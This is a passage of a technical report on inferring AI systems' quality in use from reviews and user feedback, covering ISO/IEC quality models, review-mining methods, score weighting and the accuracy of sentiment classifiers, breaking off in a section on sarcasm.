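# Measuring how well AI systems serve their users from reviews and other feedback

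## Quality in use and what it takes to infer it from reviews

In software engineering, quality in use means the effect that using a system has on its users and others affected, in a specified context of use: who uses the system, for which tasks, and under what conditions. A developer can time a program or count its crashes in a laboratory, but can observe its quality in use only when people use it for their own purposes. Developers usually can't watch that happen, but they do see feedback such as star ratings and written reviews. Review mining uses software to extract opinions, complaints and requests from large numbers of these reviews. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to turn the results into a score for quality in use.

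AI systems such as ChatGPT seem well suited to the same approach because they have many users and collect several kinds of feedback. But those users want very different things, and two people who type the same question may end up rating different answers. Whether we can still infer from the feedback how well such a system serves people depends on several assumptions and on exactly what "serving people well" means.

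### What the term covers

ISO/IEC 25019 (2023) is the current standard on quality in use from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines quality in use as how far a system, in a given context of use, meets or surpasses what its stakeholders need to reach "specified beneficial goals or outcomes".

Suppose a tenant uses a chatbot to draft a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit. Quality in use covers whether the tenant ends up with a letter that works, how long it takes, and whether the letter contains a legal mistake that costs money. It also covers the consequences for the landlord, who never used the chatbot, because ISO/IEC count indirect users as well as direct ones. They call the consequences for the direct user an "effect" and those for everyone else an "influence".

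Product quality, by contrast, is a property of the system itself. *In use qualities from ISO/IEC 25010*, a summary of the 2011 standard by the French computer science institute IRIT, lists eight characteristics: functional suitability, reliability, performance efficiency, usability, security, compatibility, maintainability and portability. The tenant may still lose the deposit even if the chatbot replies in a second, never goes down and keeps every conversation confidential.

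Benchmark scores also differ from quality in use, because benchmarks usually put a fixed set of questions to a model with no user present. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the difference users make by taking 396 questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, and comparing the accuracy of two models working alone with that of people who chatted with the same models to find the answer. The models, both old by now, were GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Working alone, GPT-4o led by 25 percentage points on average. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they had first tried the question themselves. Across questions, a model's accuracy alone correlated with its accuracy with users at only about 0.45, whereas sampling noise alone would have left a correlation of 0.88 or more. Users left information out of their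 prompts, and they sometimes caught a model's mistakes, of which Llama made more.

Programming shows a similar gap. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade code changes written by AI. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 such changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Their verdicts were noisy, though, because they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR therefore reports the AI's results relative to that figure.

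Satisfaction is only one part of quality in use, though people often treat it as the whole. In the 2011 model, it includes "usefulness", which is how satisfied users are with their *perceived* achievement of their goals. Effectiveness, a separate characteristic, covers whether they actually achieved them. The tenant, for example, can be delighted with a letter that cites a repealed law. In *From Standards to Practice*, Hastings and Reinhold argue from their review of 38 studies that most evaluations of quality in use have amounted to usability studies, which omit trustworthiness, accessibility and freedom from risk or leave them implicit.

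Popularity is even less direct evidence of quality in use, because people also choose products for their price, out of habit or because they know of no alternative. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, but that figure alone doesn't show how well it served them. Counting the users who come back helps a little, though *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) points out that the count can show that a dissatisfied user left but not why.

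### Five characteristics, then three

Much of the work on reviews and quality in use still relies on the 2011 standard, ISO/IEC 25010, which has five characteristics:

- Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. A simple measure is the number of tasks completed divided by the number attempted.
- Efficiency is what users spend in getting there. One measure is the share of task time that is productive. If the tenant takes 40 minutes over the letter and loses 10 of them to correcting the chatbot's errors, it is 0.75.
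- Satisfaction is the degree to which the system satisfies users' needs, and divides into usefulness, trust, pleasure and comfort.
- Freedom from risk is how far the system reduces risks to money, health, life and the environment.
- Context coverage is whether the other four hold up in every specified context of use, and also in contexts that nobody specified in advance.

In November 2023 ISO/IEC replaced these with three characteristics. The table lists each one with its sub-characteristics, taken from arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, and one measure from Fukuzumi (2026), *Measurement and Quantification of Quality Characteristics In Quality-in-Use*, which proposes a way to quantify the new model.

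| Characteristic | Meaning | Sub-characteristics | A measure in Fukuzumi's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficialness | Benefit that results from use | Usability, accessibility, suitability | Share of the specified quality-in-use requirements that the product meets |
| Freedom from risk | How far the system reduces risks to finances, life, health, society and the environment | Economic, environmental and societal, health, human life | Share of users who report a health problem |
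| Acceptability | How favourably people respond when they accept or install the system | Experience, trustworthiness, compliance | Share of defined user requirements that users can confirm the system satisfies |

Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction remain in the model as components of usability, which is one of three parts of beneficialness. Satisfaction is therefore no longer at the top level. The measures are less developed than the model. Fukuzumi writes usability as a function of its three components without giving the function, expects the weights in such formulas to differ from case to case, and leaves both listed measures for risk to human life unspecified. Anyone who wants a single number for quality in use has to choose the weights, and a chatbot that is quick but sometimes dangerous can score well or badly depending on that choice.

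### The context of use of a chatbot

The 2023 standard drops context coverage from the list. A specified context of use is now a prerequisite of quality in use, no longer something to score, and according to the official summary (IEC, 2023), evaluators must specify the context again when it changes. This is sensible for payroll software. The users are payroll clerks, the task is paying staff, and someone can rewrite the specification if the company starts using the software to pay contractors.

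A general-purpose chatbot has no such list of tasks. Chatterji and colleagues found that three topics, practical guidance, seeking information and writing, made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, but these categories are broad enough to include both a workout plan and a question about chest pain. The mix of uses also changed, with messages unrelated to work growing from 53% of the total to more than 70%. forklightning, a newsletter by one of the paper's authors, dates the near-even split to June 2024 and attributes more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use to existing users, rather than to new users with different interests. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants also began with a narrow set of uses and gradually took more sensitive matters to ChatGPT, including health and mental health.

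An evaluator can still study a single context of use, such as adults without legal training drafting letters in English. But star ratings don't include the context in which the product was used. Ratings from two different years may describe the same product in different contexts, and under a strict reading of the standard, those are two separate measurements.

ISO/IEC also have a quality model specifically for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059. ISO justify it by saying that AI systems do not always give the same output for the same input and that their behaviour can change over time. The model adds little about use. In the first edition, ISO/IEC (2023) kept the 2011 model and added two sub-characteristics to quality in use. Transparency, under satisfaction, is the degree to which the people concerned receive appropriate information about the AI system. Societal and ethical risk mitigation covers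 matters such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Most of the new material concerns the product, for example its robustness and how readily a user can intervene in its workings.

A draft second edition, on which voting closed in March 2026, follows the three-part model. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* lists its extensions to quality in use as transparency, societal and ethical risk mitigation, and environmental risk mitigation. Only transparency and ethics are new, since the general model already includes environmental and societal risk. The official guidance on evaluating AI systems, as iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024* (2024) summarises it, still uses the older list of characteristics, from effectiveness to context coverage, so evaluators today will encounter both sets of terms. They still need to specify a context of use with either set.

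### Kinds of feedback and how software reads them

The direct way to measure quality in use is to agree on a set of tasks with users and observe how well they complete them. In *Towards Resolving Software Quality-in-Use Measurement Challenges*, Atoum, Bong and Kulathuramaiyer (2015) argued that this is hard because tasks vary between programs, users of public online software take no part in its development, their needs change, and nobody can specify goals related to enjoyment in advance. They proposed using reviews instead, where "this software is fast", for example, would count as a comment on efficiency.

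Users of AI systems now leave feedback in more forms than reviews. Explicit feedback consists of ratings that they give on purpose:

- Stars: someone gives a chatbot's app two stars out of five in an app store.
- Review text: under the two stars the same person writes, "Good answers, but it keeps signing me out."
- Thumbs: a user presses thumbs down beneath one answer that got a date wrong.
- Pairwise votes: a website shows two answers to the same question side by side, and the user picks the left one as better.

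Implicit feedback consists of signs of how satisfied users are in what they do or type next, unprompted. The main kind here is the follow-up message. Nam and colleagues studied a coding assistant inside Google, and their examples include a happy message containing "Thanks, that fixed the build error" and an unhappy one, "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" Search engines and recommender systems have long learned from implicit signals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives chatbots a practical reason to do the same, since asking users for feedback can disrupt what they are doing.

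A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, while a star rating may sum up months of using the whole app. A pairwise vote records only which of two answers the user preferred, so it doesn't show whether the answers were poor or excellent.

Stars, thumbs and votes can be counted directly, but software has to classify text first. Sentiment analysis labels a text as positive, neutral or negative, sometimes on a finer scale. Nam and colleagues used five levels, scored from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). An aspect is the thing an opinion is about, such as accuracy, price or sign-in. The review above is positive about the answers and negative about sign-in, and a single sentiment label would lose that distinction.

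To check a classifier, researchers compare its output with human labels, which people assign by reading the texts. Accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly, can be misleading when one class is much more common than another. If 90 of 100 reviews are positive and 10 are negative, a classifier that calls every review positive is 90% accurate but finds none of the negative ones. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight by taking the plain average of their F1 scores. A class's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the texts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the texts deserving a label that get it. In this example, F1 is 0.95 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class, so macro-F1 is 0.47.

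People disagree about labels too, and Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance. If p is the share of texts on which they agree and c the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). Suppose two people each mark 80 of 100 reviews positive and 20 negative, and agree on 84. They would agree on 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5, well below the raw agreement of 84%. The two people who labelled messages for Nam and colleagues reached 0.72. Kappa depends heavily on the question asked. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, studied users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its kappa was 0.82 for whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes, but only 0.55 for the user's intent.

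### Six premises

If an AI app averages 4.6 stars and most of its written reviews are favorable, concluding that the AI system has high quality in use still requires six premises. More ratings cannot replace any of them. A million ratings nearly eliminate the random error in an average, but they do not reduce an error that all of them share.

1. The software reads the opinion correctly. "Brilliant, it has invented another court case" is a complaint, and a classifier that goes by the first word will file it as praise.
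2. The opinion concerns the AI's answers. Users also review the price, the sign-in page and the company.
3. Those who give feedback resemble those who do not, or analysts can correct for the difference. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever press a thumb. If they are unlike the rest, the result is selection bias.
4. Feedback is sincere and independent. Each rating has to come from a real user's own experience, so paid reviews and repeat votes break this premise, and so do ratings that echo the ones already on display.
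5. A score means the same across people and over time. One person's four stars may be another's five, and an answer that earned five stars two years ago might earn three from the same person now.
6. Satisfaction tracks the other parts of quality in use. Satisfied users must also tend to be the ones who reached their goals, at a reasonable cost and without harm to themselves or to people like the landlord, who never get to rate anything. Nam and colleagues concede the difficulty for their own method: a correct answer can frustrate a user who does not understand it, and a plausible answer with a subtle mistake can please.

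## How review mining turns text into a quality score

Atoum and colleagues turned to reviews because using them doesn't require an evaluator to agree on tasks with users and then observe those users. In *Measuring Software Quality in Use*, Atoum and Bong (2015) surveyed the alternatives to the ISO measures and found that several also relied on set tasks followed by a questionnaire.

But reviews leave out the counts that the task-based measures use. A user who writes "It couldn't open my spreadsheet" reports one failure but not how many other files opened. An effectiveness score of +0.4 from reviews therefore measures the balance of opinion about effectiveness, not the share of tasks that users completed.

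Two groups have built such scores for quality in use. At Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, Leopairote (2012) developed a method in a master's thesis, *Evaluating Software Quality in Use Using User Reviews Mining*, and Leopairote, Surarerks and Prompoon (2013) published it as a conference paper under the same title. A group including Atoum and Bong at Universiti Malaysia Sarawak proposed a series of frameworks. Both groups follow roughly the same steps: collect reviews, filter out the uninformative ones, split the rest into sentences, assign each sentence to a quality characteristic, classify its polarity (positive, negative or neutral), and combine the results.

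### Collecting, filtering and splitting

In May 2012, Leopairote collected the latest 100 reviews for each of 30 programs from CNET, a software review and download site. About two thirds of the 3,000 reviews gave four or five stars, 8% gave three, and about a quarter gave one or two.

Atoum, Bong and Kulathuramaiyer (2015), in *Building a Pilot Software Quality-in-Use Benchmark Dataset*, instead took ten reviews at each star rating to cover the whole range. This makes sense for training and testing a classifier, which needs plenty of complaints to learn from, but it distorts any estimate of how common the complaints are. Suppose 5% of four- and five-star reviews mention crashes, along with 20% of three-star reviews and 50% of one- and two-star reviews. Crashes would then appear in 18% of all reviews with Leopairote's mix of stars, but in 26% with equal numbers at each rating.

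An analyst who knows the real share of each rating can correct this by weighting the ratings to match, although the result still describes only the people who write reviews. The researchers' selection rule also matters. Tan, Bong and Atoum (2014), in *Using Latent Semantic Analysis to Identify Quality in Use (QU) Indicators*, say the group selected the top 10% of reviews at each rating, which would have kept the proportions.

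The next step is to discard reviews that contain no information about the product. Atoum and Bong, in *A Framework to Predict Software "Quality in Use" from Software Reviews*, give two examples, "I just don't like this product" and "The product took forever to be here". For the benchmark dataset, Atoum and colleagues removed incomplete and garbled reviews, and those with fewer than 15 characters in the fields for pros, cons or summary. Length is a crude test of usefulness, because "Works for me" has only 12 characters, yet Atoum and Otoom (2016), in *Mining Software Quality from Software Reviews*, cite it as a typical favourable opinion in a software review.

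Splitting is hard because people put several opinions into one sentence. Atoum and Otoom quote a sentence that is half positive and half negative, from a reviewer who had been satisfied with the antivirus program AVG for years until it warned that a component was not active. The Malaysian group split sentences with software and then divided the mixed ones by hand. Leopairote split only at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but let a sentence count towards more than one characteristic. Each sentence still had a single polarity, so "Fast, but it crashes" would probably be scored as neutral on both speed and safety.

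### Assigning sentences to characteristics

Leopairote's thesis used an earlier standard than the 2011 one, its predecessor ISO 9126, which divides quality in use into four characteristics: effectiveness, productivity, safety and satisfaction. Leopairote started from the definitions and measures in ISO 9126 to compile keywords for each characteristic, and called the full set an ontology. A sentence belongs to a characteristic if it contains any grammatical form of one of that characteristic's keywords.

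Compared with expert labels, the keywords had an average precision of 0.73 and recall of 0.42, so they missed more than half of the relevant sentences. To catch more of them, Leopairote added synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of related words. For "fast", WordNet supplied "quick" and "slow", but also "debauched" and "loyal". Three rounds of expansion raised recall to 0.87 but lowered precision to 0.23, and the original list remained the better one. The experts linked only 11,217 of the 18,679 sentences to any of the four characteristics, and the other 40% do not affect the score.

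Atoum and colleagues also began with the standard's vocabulary, but got poor results because reviewers rarely write words like "effective", "efficiency" or "risk", so they tried to match meanings instead. Tan and colleagues used latent semantic analysis. This method learns which words tend to occur together in a large collection of texts, then represents each text as a point in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together, even if they share few words.

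Tan and colleagues placed 69 questionnaire items in this space, each belonging to effectiveness, efficiency or freedom from risk. "It requires a lot of time", for instance, is an efficiency item. For each review sentence, the program finds the six most similar items. If the top item's similarity is more than 0.2 above the second's, the program assigns the sentence to the top item's characteristic. Otherwise, it uses a vote among all six. The average F1 was only 0.36. For example, the program classified "it's just too buggy" as efficiency, while the annotators had chosen freedom from risk. In *A computational framework for predicting software quality-in-use from software reviews*, Atoum (2015) later developed a weighted measure of sentence similarity and reported that it outperformed the methods chosen for comparison.

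A better similarity measure can't recover characteristics that the scheme leaves out. The group's early framework sorts sentences into only three of the 2011 standard's five characteristics. Atoum and colleagues dropped context coverage because they assumed that all users understand software equally well and have followed the installation guide. This assumption is doubtful for an antivirus program and false for a chatbot.

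They postponed satisfaction because satisfied reviewers may be reacting to the price or the delivery, and because satisfaction should follow anyway once the other three characteristics are good. Dropping it reduced the dataset from 3,013 sentences to 2,036.

The results in Leopairote's thesis cast doubt on the second reason. Leopairote fitted an equation that predicts a review's stars from its scores on all four characteristics. Moving from neutral to positive on satisfaction raised the predicted rating by 1.19 stars, compared with 0.49 for safety and 0.32 each for effectiveness and productivity. If satisfaction simply followed from the other three, including it should have added little to the prediction. But many of the satisfaction sentences may have been remarks like "I love it", which more or less repeat the star rating.

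The three remaining labels also mean something different from what their names suggest. In the dataset, freedom from risk mostly covers crashes, bugs and freezes, while in the standard it refers to harm to people, their money and the environment. The five words most typical of it in the group's earlier work were "issue", "trouble", "error", "freeze" and "fix". Text labeled as effectiveness includes "the color schemes are absolutely atrocious!" An AI system that never crashed but gave dangerous medical advice could get a good risk score from a classifier trained on these labels.

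People also found the labels hard to assign. Cohen's kappa for the three annotators' choice of characteristic was 0.46, 0.58 and 0.69. Atoum and colleagues removed the sentences on which all three disagreed, so the benchmark is probably easier than real reviews.

### Classifying polarity

Leopairote started from lists of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words. General lists can misclassify words used to describe software, so Leopairote also derived rules from CNET's separate fields for pros and cons, and dropped any listed word that contradicted them. In the thesis's example, "cheap" is on the negative list but appears among the pros, so it no longer counts as negative. A "not" or "never" reverses the result.

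These rules raised accuracy by about four percentage points over the word lists alone, even though the assumption behind them was weak. Experts judged only 56% of the sentences under "pros" to be positive and 23% of those under "cons" to be negative, with most of the rest neutral. Single words are also unreliable because their meaning depends on the sentence. Atoum and Otoom give the example of "quick", which is praise in "Loads quick, scans quick too!" but also appears in a complaint from a user who had always wanted "a quick disable function".

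### Combining the labels into a score

Leopairote calculates the score in three stages:

1. A sentence scores +1, 0 or −1 on each characteristic it concerns, according to its polarity.
2. A review's score on a characteristic is the sign of the sum of its sentence scores. Two positive sentences and one negative one give +1.
3. The product's score is the average over all reviews that concern the characteristic, and lies between −1 and +1.

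The second stage prevents one long, angry review from outweighing many short ones, but it can reverse the result. If one reviewer describes five separate safety problems, one per sentence, and two others each write one favourable sentence about safety, counting reviews gives (−1 + 1 + 1) / 3, or +0.33, while counting sentences gives (2 − 5) / 7, or −0.43.

The calculation ignores dates because Leopairote expected noticeable changes in quality to come with a new version, which would count as a new product. This assumption works less well for a chatbot whose provider can replace the model without changing the product's name.

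The thesis reports the four product scores separately. Atoum and colleagues proposed combining the characteristics in a linear score, which multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a characteristic's net score is its number of positive sentences minus its number of negative ones, divided by the sum of the two, and 200 sentences about a product divide as follows:

| Characteristic | Positive | Negative | Net score | Equal weight | Weight by mentions |
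|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 70 | 30 | +0.40 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Efficiency | 24 | 36 | −0.20 | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Freedom from risk | 10 | 30 | −0.50 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| Overall score | | | | −0.10 | +0.04 |

The same reviews give the product a negative score with equal weights and a positive score with weights based on the number of mentions. The overall score turns positive once effectiveness has more than about 47% of the weight, if efficiency and risk share the rest equally.

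In this example, weighting by mentions gives the same +0.04 as ignoring the characteristics and pooling all 104 positive and 96 negative sentences. This weighting may look neutral because it leaves the choice to the reviewers, but it treats how often people mention something as a measure of how much it matters. A chatbot's interface affects everyone who uses it, while few people will ever have a dangerous answer to report, so risk would get a small weight however serious the harm.

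Leopairote tested several sets of weights by using the weighted total to predict whether a reviewer had given more than three stars, exactly three, or fewer. On 1,140 reviews, the predictions were correct 56.7% of the time with equal weights and 58.6% with weights based on mentions. Predictions based only on whether a review had more positive or negative sentences, ignoring the characteristics, were correct 58.1% of the time, six fewer reviews than with the mention-based weights.

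Stars would be a poor guide to the weights even if the differences were larger, because the weights that best predict stars reflect what pleases reviewers, and quality in use also includes harm they haven't noticed. The right weights depend on the context of use, so a hospital and a games studio would reasonably choose different ones. The safest practice is to publish the separate scores along with the total, and to state the range of weights over which the conclusion holds. An evaluator can also set a minimum score for risk, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for a dangerous product.

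### App stores and language models

Research on app stores developed alongside this work but had a more modest aim, to help developers decide what to fix or build next. *User Feedback in the AppStore* (Pagano and Maalej, 2013) found bug reports and feature requests in app reviews, among a great deal of general praise and criticism. *How Do Users Like This Feature?* (Guzman and Maalej, 2014) extracted the app features that reviewers mentioned and estimated the sentiment towards each one. AR-Miner, a tool from Chen and colleagues (2014), filters out uninformative reviews, groups the rest by topic and ranks the groups by importance.

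A ranked list of problems requires much less from the data than a quality score does. One clear bug report is useful even if its author is nothing like the average user, and a developer can work through the list without combining speed and safety into a single number.

Language models have since made the middle of the pipeline much easier. By 2023, Liang, Hou and colleagues had used one for part of this work in *Sentiment analysis for software quality assessment*. A GPT model labeled 4,499 review texts as positive, negative or neutral, and two of the researchers checked the labels by hand. The two agreed with 3,523 labels and corrected the rest, and only four of the disagreements were between positive and negative. The team then trained a smaller classifier on the corrected labels, but they still linked reviews to quality attributes with a keyword list they had mapped by hand.

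With the models of 2025 and 2026, an analyst no longer needs the keyword list or the training set. The analyst gives the model a whole review and the ISO definitions, and asks for every opinion with its characteristic and polarity. "Fast, but it crashes" yields two opinions. There is no longer a technical reason to stop at three characteristics. The model can also record the context of use when a reviewer mentions it, for example that the app is for a child's homework.

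The analyst still has to choose the sample, the unit of counting and the weights. Switching to a newer model halfway through a comparison is a new source of error, because the scores may change even though opinions haven't. The same model version should therefore label all the reviews.

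## Whether software reads the opinion correctly, sarcasm included

Every score built from reviews starts with polarity labels. If a classifier labels a complaint as praise, the product gains a point it should have lost, and no later step in the calculation corrects the error. The effect of these errors depends on how often they happen and whether they are equally common across the products an analyst wants to compare.

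Software engineering researchers have compared automatic labels with human ones for more than a decade. They mostly test on messages between developers, which are more technical and more often neutral than app reviews, so their results probably understate how well the same software would do on reviews.

### Early tools that disagreed with people and with each other

For years the most popular tool in this research was SentiStrength, which gives each word a positive or negative score and adds up the scores. Its creators developed it on comments from MySpace, a social network. In 2014, Tourani, Jiang and Adams ran it on the mailing lists of two open-source projects, Tomcat and Ant. *Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (Lin, Zampetti and colleagues, 2018) reports that its precision was about 30% for positive sentences and 13% for negative ones, so roughly seven out of eight sentences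 it labelled negative were not negative.

When negative sentences are rare, precision can be this low even if a tool classifies most sentences correctly. Suppose 30 of 1,000 sentences are negative. A tool that finds 20 of them and wrongly flags 97 of the other 970 has a precision of only 17% (20 of 117), although it classifies 90% of those 970 correctly.

Three years later, *On Negative Results when using Sentiment Analysis Tools for Software Engineering Research* (Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues) compared SentiStrength and three other tools with human labels. Four people had labelled 392 developer comments by emotion, and the study kept only the 265 with consistent labels, so the test left out the comments that people found hardest. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which confusing positive with negative counts twice as much as confusing either with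 neutral. The tools' agreement with people ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, and their agreement with each other ranged from −0.14, which is worse than chance, to 0.25.

One developer reported that a memory leak was gone and ended the comment with "Thanks!" All four people who labelled the comment chose "love". SentiStrength classified it as neutral and the other three tools classified it as negative, one of them partly because of the word "No" in "No such leak". Ordinary technical words such as "commit" and "patch" also caused errors, because general dictionaries give them emotional meanings.

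One remedy is to keep only the texts on which several tools agree. When Jongeling and colleagues did this with SentiStrength and NLTK, a general text-processing toolkit, agreement with people rose to 0.65, but only 138 of 262 comments remained. With all four tools, agreement was 0.72, but only 53 comments remained. This method is poorly suited to a quality score because the remaining texts are likely to be the plainly worded ones, and people with plain opinions may not be typical of reviewers.

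Tools can disagree about single comments and still lead to the same conclusions, so the team also repeated two published studies with a different tool. Using SentiStrength, Guzman and colleagues had found that developers' comments on code changes in GitHub were more negative on Mondays and in projects written in Java. With NLTK, Monday had the least negative average of the week, and comments in C projects were more negative than those in Java projects. Even with SentiStrength, the Java result was no longer statistically significant once the team had rebuilt the dataset, so the choice of tool was not the only problem.

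The other study, by Pletea and colleagues, had found that discussions about security were more negative than other discussions. This finding held with both NLTK and SentiStrength, but the percentages depended heavily on the tool. NLTK labelled 70% of security discussions about code changes negative, against 53% of the others, while SentiStrength labelled 31% and 24% negative. A statement such as "31% of the feedback is negative" therefore means little without the name of the tool and its error rates.

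Two sentiment analysis tools can lead to opposite conclusions even on a large dataset. Across more than 360,000 resolved issues from Gnome, a desktop environment for Linux, NLTK's labels suggested that positively worded issues took longer to resolve than negative ones, while SentiStrength's labels suggested the opposite. Both results were statistically significant.

### Forty thousand labels and a count that was right by accident

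Lin and colleagues wanted to use opinions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, to recommend software libraries to programmers. They knew that adding up word scores would fail on a sentence like "I would not recommend this library, even though it is robust and fast", which has two words of praise. So they chose Stanford CoreNLP, a neural network that scores a sentence's sentiment based on how its phrases combine. It had been trained on movie reviews, so they set out to retrain it.

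The network needs a label for every word and phrase as well as for the whole sentence. Five of the researchers spent about 90 hours assigning two labels to each of 19,962 words, phrases and sentences, all taken from just 1,500 sentences. After the retraining, precision and recall on negative sentences were both 36.5%, and the team abandoned the recommender.

They then tested four other options on the same sentences, including SentiStrength-SE, a version of SentiStrength adapted to software engineering. No tool reached 40% on both precision and recall for negative sentences, though some did well on one of the two. People had labelled 178 of the 1,500 sentences negative, and the tools' counts were very different:

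| Tool | Sentences labelled negative | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|
| NLTK | 24 | 15 |
| SentiStrength-SE | 66 | 33 |
| Stanford CoreNLP, retrained | 178 | 65 |
| SentiStrength | 194 | 77 |
| Stanford CoreNLP, original | 841 | 149 |

The retrained network labelled 178 sentences negative, the same total as the human labels, but 113 of its 178 were wrong. It also missed 113 sentences that were negative, so the two errors cancelled. They would not cancel on a different mix of texts. If the same error rates applied to a forum where 40% of sentences were negative, the network would label only about 20% negative. Checking that a classifier's total matches the human total is therefore not enough.

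The tools did better on 341 app reviews, because reviewers usually say openly what they like or dislike. Even so, SentiStrength found only 34% of the negative reviews and NLTK only 17%. The original CoreNLP, which was trained on movie reviews, found 75%. Retraining it on Stack Overflow made it worse at app reviews, and its recall on positive ones fell from 72% to 25%. All the tools were poor at recognising neutral reviews, with a precision of 18% at best.

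Other groups also built tools specifically for software engineering. Novielli and colleagues tested whether these tools were safe to use without further adjustment. They repeated two earlier studies and compared several tools' results with human labels on 600 documents. According to *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Irsan and colleagues, 2023), they found that the tools could still give conflicting answers at a detailed level and needed tuning or retraining for each platform.

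In *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*, Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) later compared tools on ten datasets. The specialised tools did not beat general transformer models on any of them. Transformers are neural networks that interpret each word in the context of the whole text. The researchers first had to fine-tune these models, which meant training them further on labelled examples from each dataset.

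The best model labelled 94% of app reviews correctly, but its macro-F1 was only 0.64. These were the same 341 reviews that Lin's team had labelled, and only 25 of them are neutral. A classifier that does very well on praise and complaints but never recognises a neutral review would have a macro-F1 of about 0.64. Missing neutral reviews would hardly change a count of complaints, but it would matter more for a score that averages over all reviews.

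### What language models changed

Zhang and colleagues tested three open language models from 2023, each with 13 billion parameters, giving them only an instruction and, in some tests, up to five labelled examples. On app reviews, the best of them reached a perfect macro-F1 of 1.00, compared with 0.57 for the best of the smaller models they fine-tuned.

The test contained 35 reviews, and only two or three of them can have been neutral. Even with no mistakes on 35 reviews, the true error rate could be as high as 8% at the usual 95% confidence level. The perfect score was also the best result from 18 combinations of model and prompt tested on the same reviews, so it was probably partly due to luck.

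*Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (Alfayez and Binkhonain, 2026) used the same dataset and reported a best score of 0.61 for models without fine-tuning. But the model with that score, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, made only four mistakes in 35 reviews. Missing the few neutral reviews would again account for most of the gap.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. In Zhang's tests, the model Vicuna scored 0.98, 0.82 or 0.74 on the app reviews, depending on which of three similar prompts was used. On Stack Overflow sentences, WizardLM's scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. No language model scored above 0.65 on those sentences, while the best fine-tuned smaller model reached 0.68.

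Saifullah, Azmain and Hye (2025) tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o-mini, in *Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*. Without fine-tuning, it scored 0.71 on Stack Overflow and 0.72 on GitHub comments. On Stack Overflow, it missed about a third of the negative sentences, and about a third of its negative labels were wrong. Fine-tuning raised the GitHub score to 0.93 but lowered the Stack Overflow score to 0.22.

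Saifullah and colleagues attribute the drop to complex language and an uneven mix of classes. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model recognised almost none of the neutral sentences, which make up nearly 80% of the dataset, while the unmodified model recognised 90% of them. A fault in the training seems at least as likely. In either case, an analyst who fine-tuned the model and skipped the test would have used a classifier that was right 13% of the time.

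All these models are several generations behind those of late 2026, and a current model would very likely make fewer mistakes. But better models can't remove every error, because some come from the labels.

Zhang and colleagues examined 46 texts that all their language models had misclassified, whatever the prompting method. The largest group, 35%, consisted of "polar facts", which are statements in a neutral tone about something most people would consider good or bad, such as "This doesn't work". Some of the datasets label such statements negative and others label them neutral, so a model that applies the same rule to every dataset will get some of them wrong.

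For quality in use, a review that reports a failure should count against the product even if it contains no emotion, as in "The app deletes my chats whenever I update it." An analyst should ask the model whether the review describes a good or bad result for the user. The prompts in Zhang's tests asked for the sentiment, without specifying whether a calm report of a failure is negative.

Another 28% of the shared errors came from differences of opinion between people. One text read "Less likely to be blocked by paranoid firewall configurations". The original label was negative, but the researchers who reviewed the errors thought it was positive, since being blocked less often is an advantage. Alfayez and Binkhonain similarly analyzed 68 texts that all their models without fine-tuning had misclassified, and attributed 60% to such differences and 22% to polar facts.

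Disagreement of this kind is common even in careful work. Two members of Lin's team gave different labels to 279 of the 1,500 Stack Overflow sentences, and a third person had to settle 51 of the 341 app reviews. Obaidi and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with a dataset's reference labels as little as 62.5% of the time. When a classifier agrees with the reference labels much more often than other people do, it may have learned the labelling habits of a few people as well as the meaning of the texts.

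### Sarcasm

A sarcastic writer says something that they don't mean, usually praise, in order to criticise or mock, and expects the reader to notice. "Brilliant, it has invented another court case" is sarcastic because the writer thinks the opposite of "brilliant". Three other ways of writing are easy to confuse with it:

- Politeness: "Thanks for all your hard work! Since Tuesday it won't open my files." The thanks may be sincere or just good manners, but the writer doesn't mean the opposite. A classifier that gives the thanks too much weight will miss the complaint.
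- Understatement: "It's not the fastest", about an answer that took two minutes. The words point in the right direction but are too weak, so the likely error is a neutral label.
- Mixed opinion: "The answers are excellent and the voice mode is useless." The writer means both halves.

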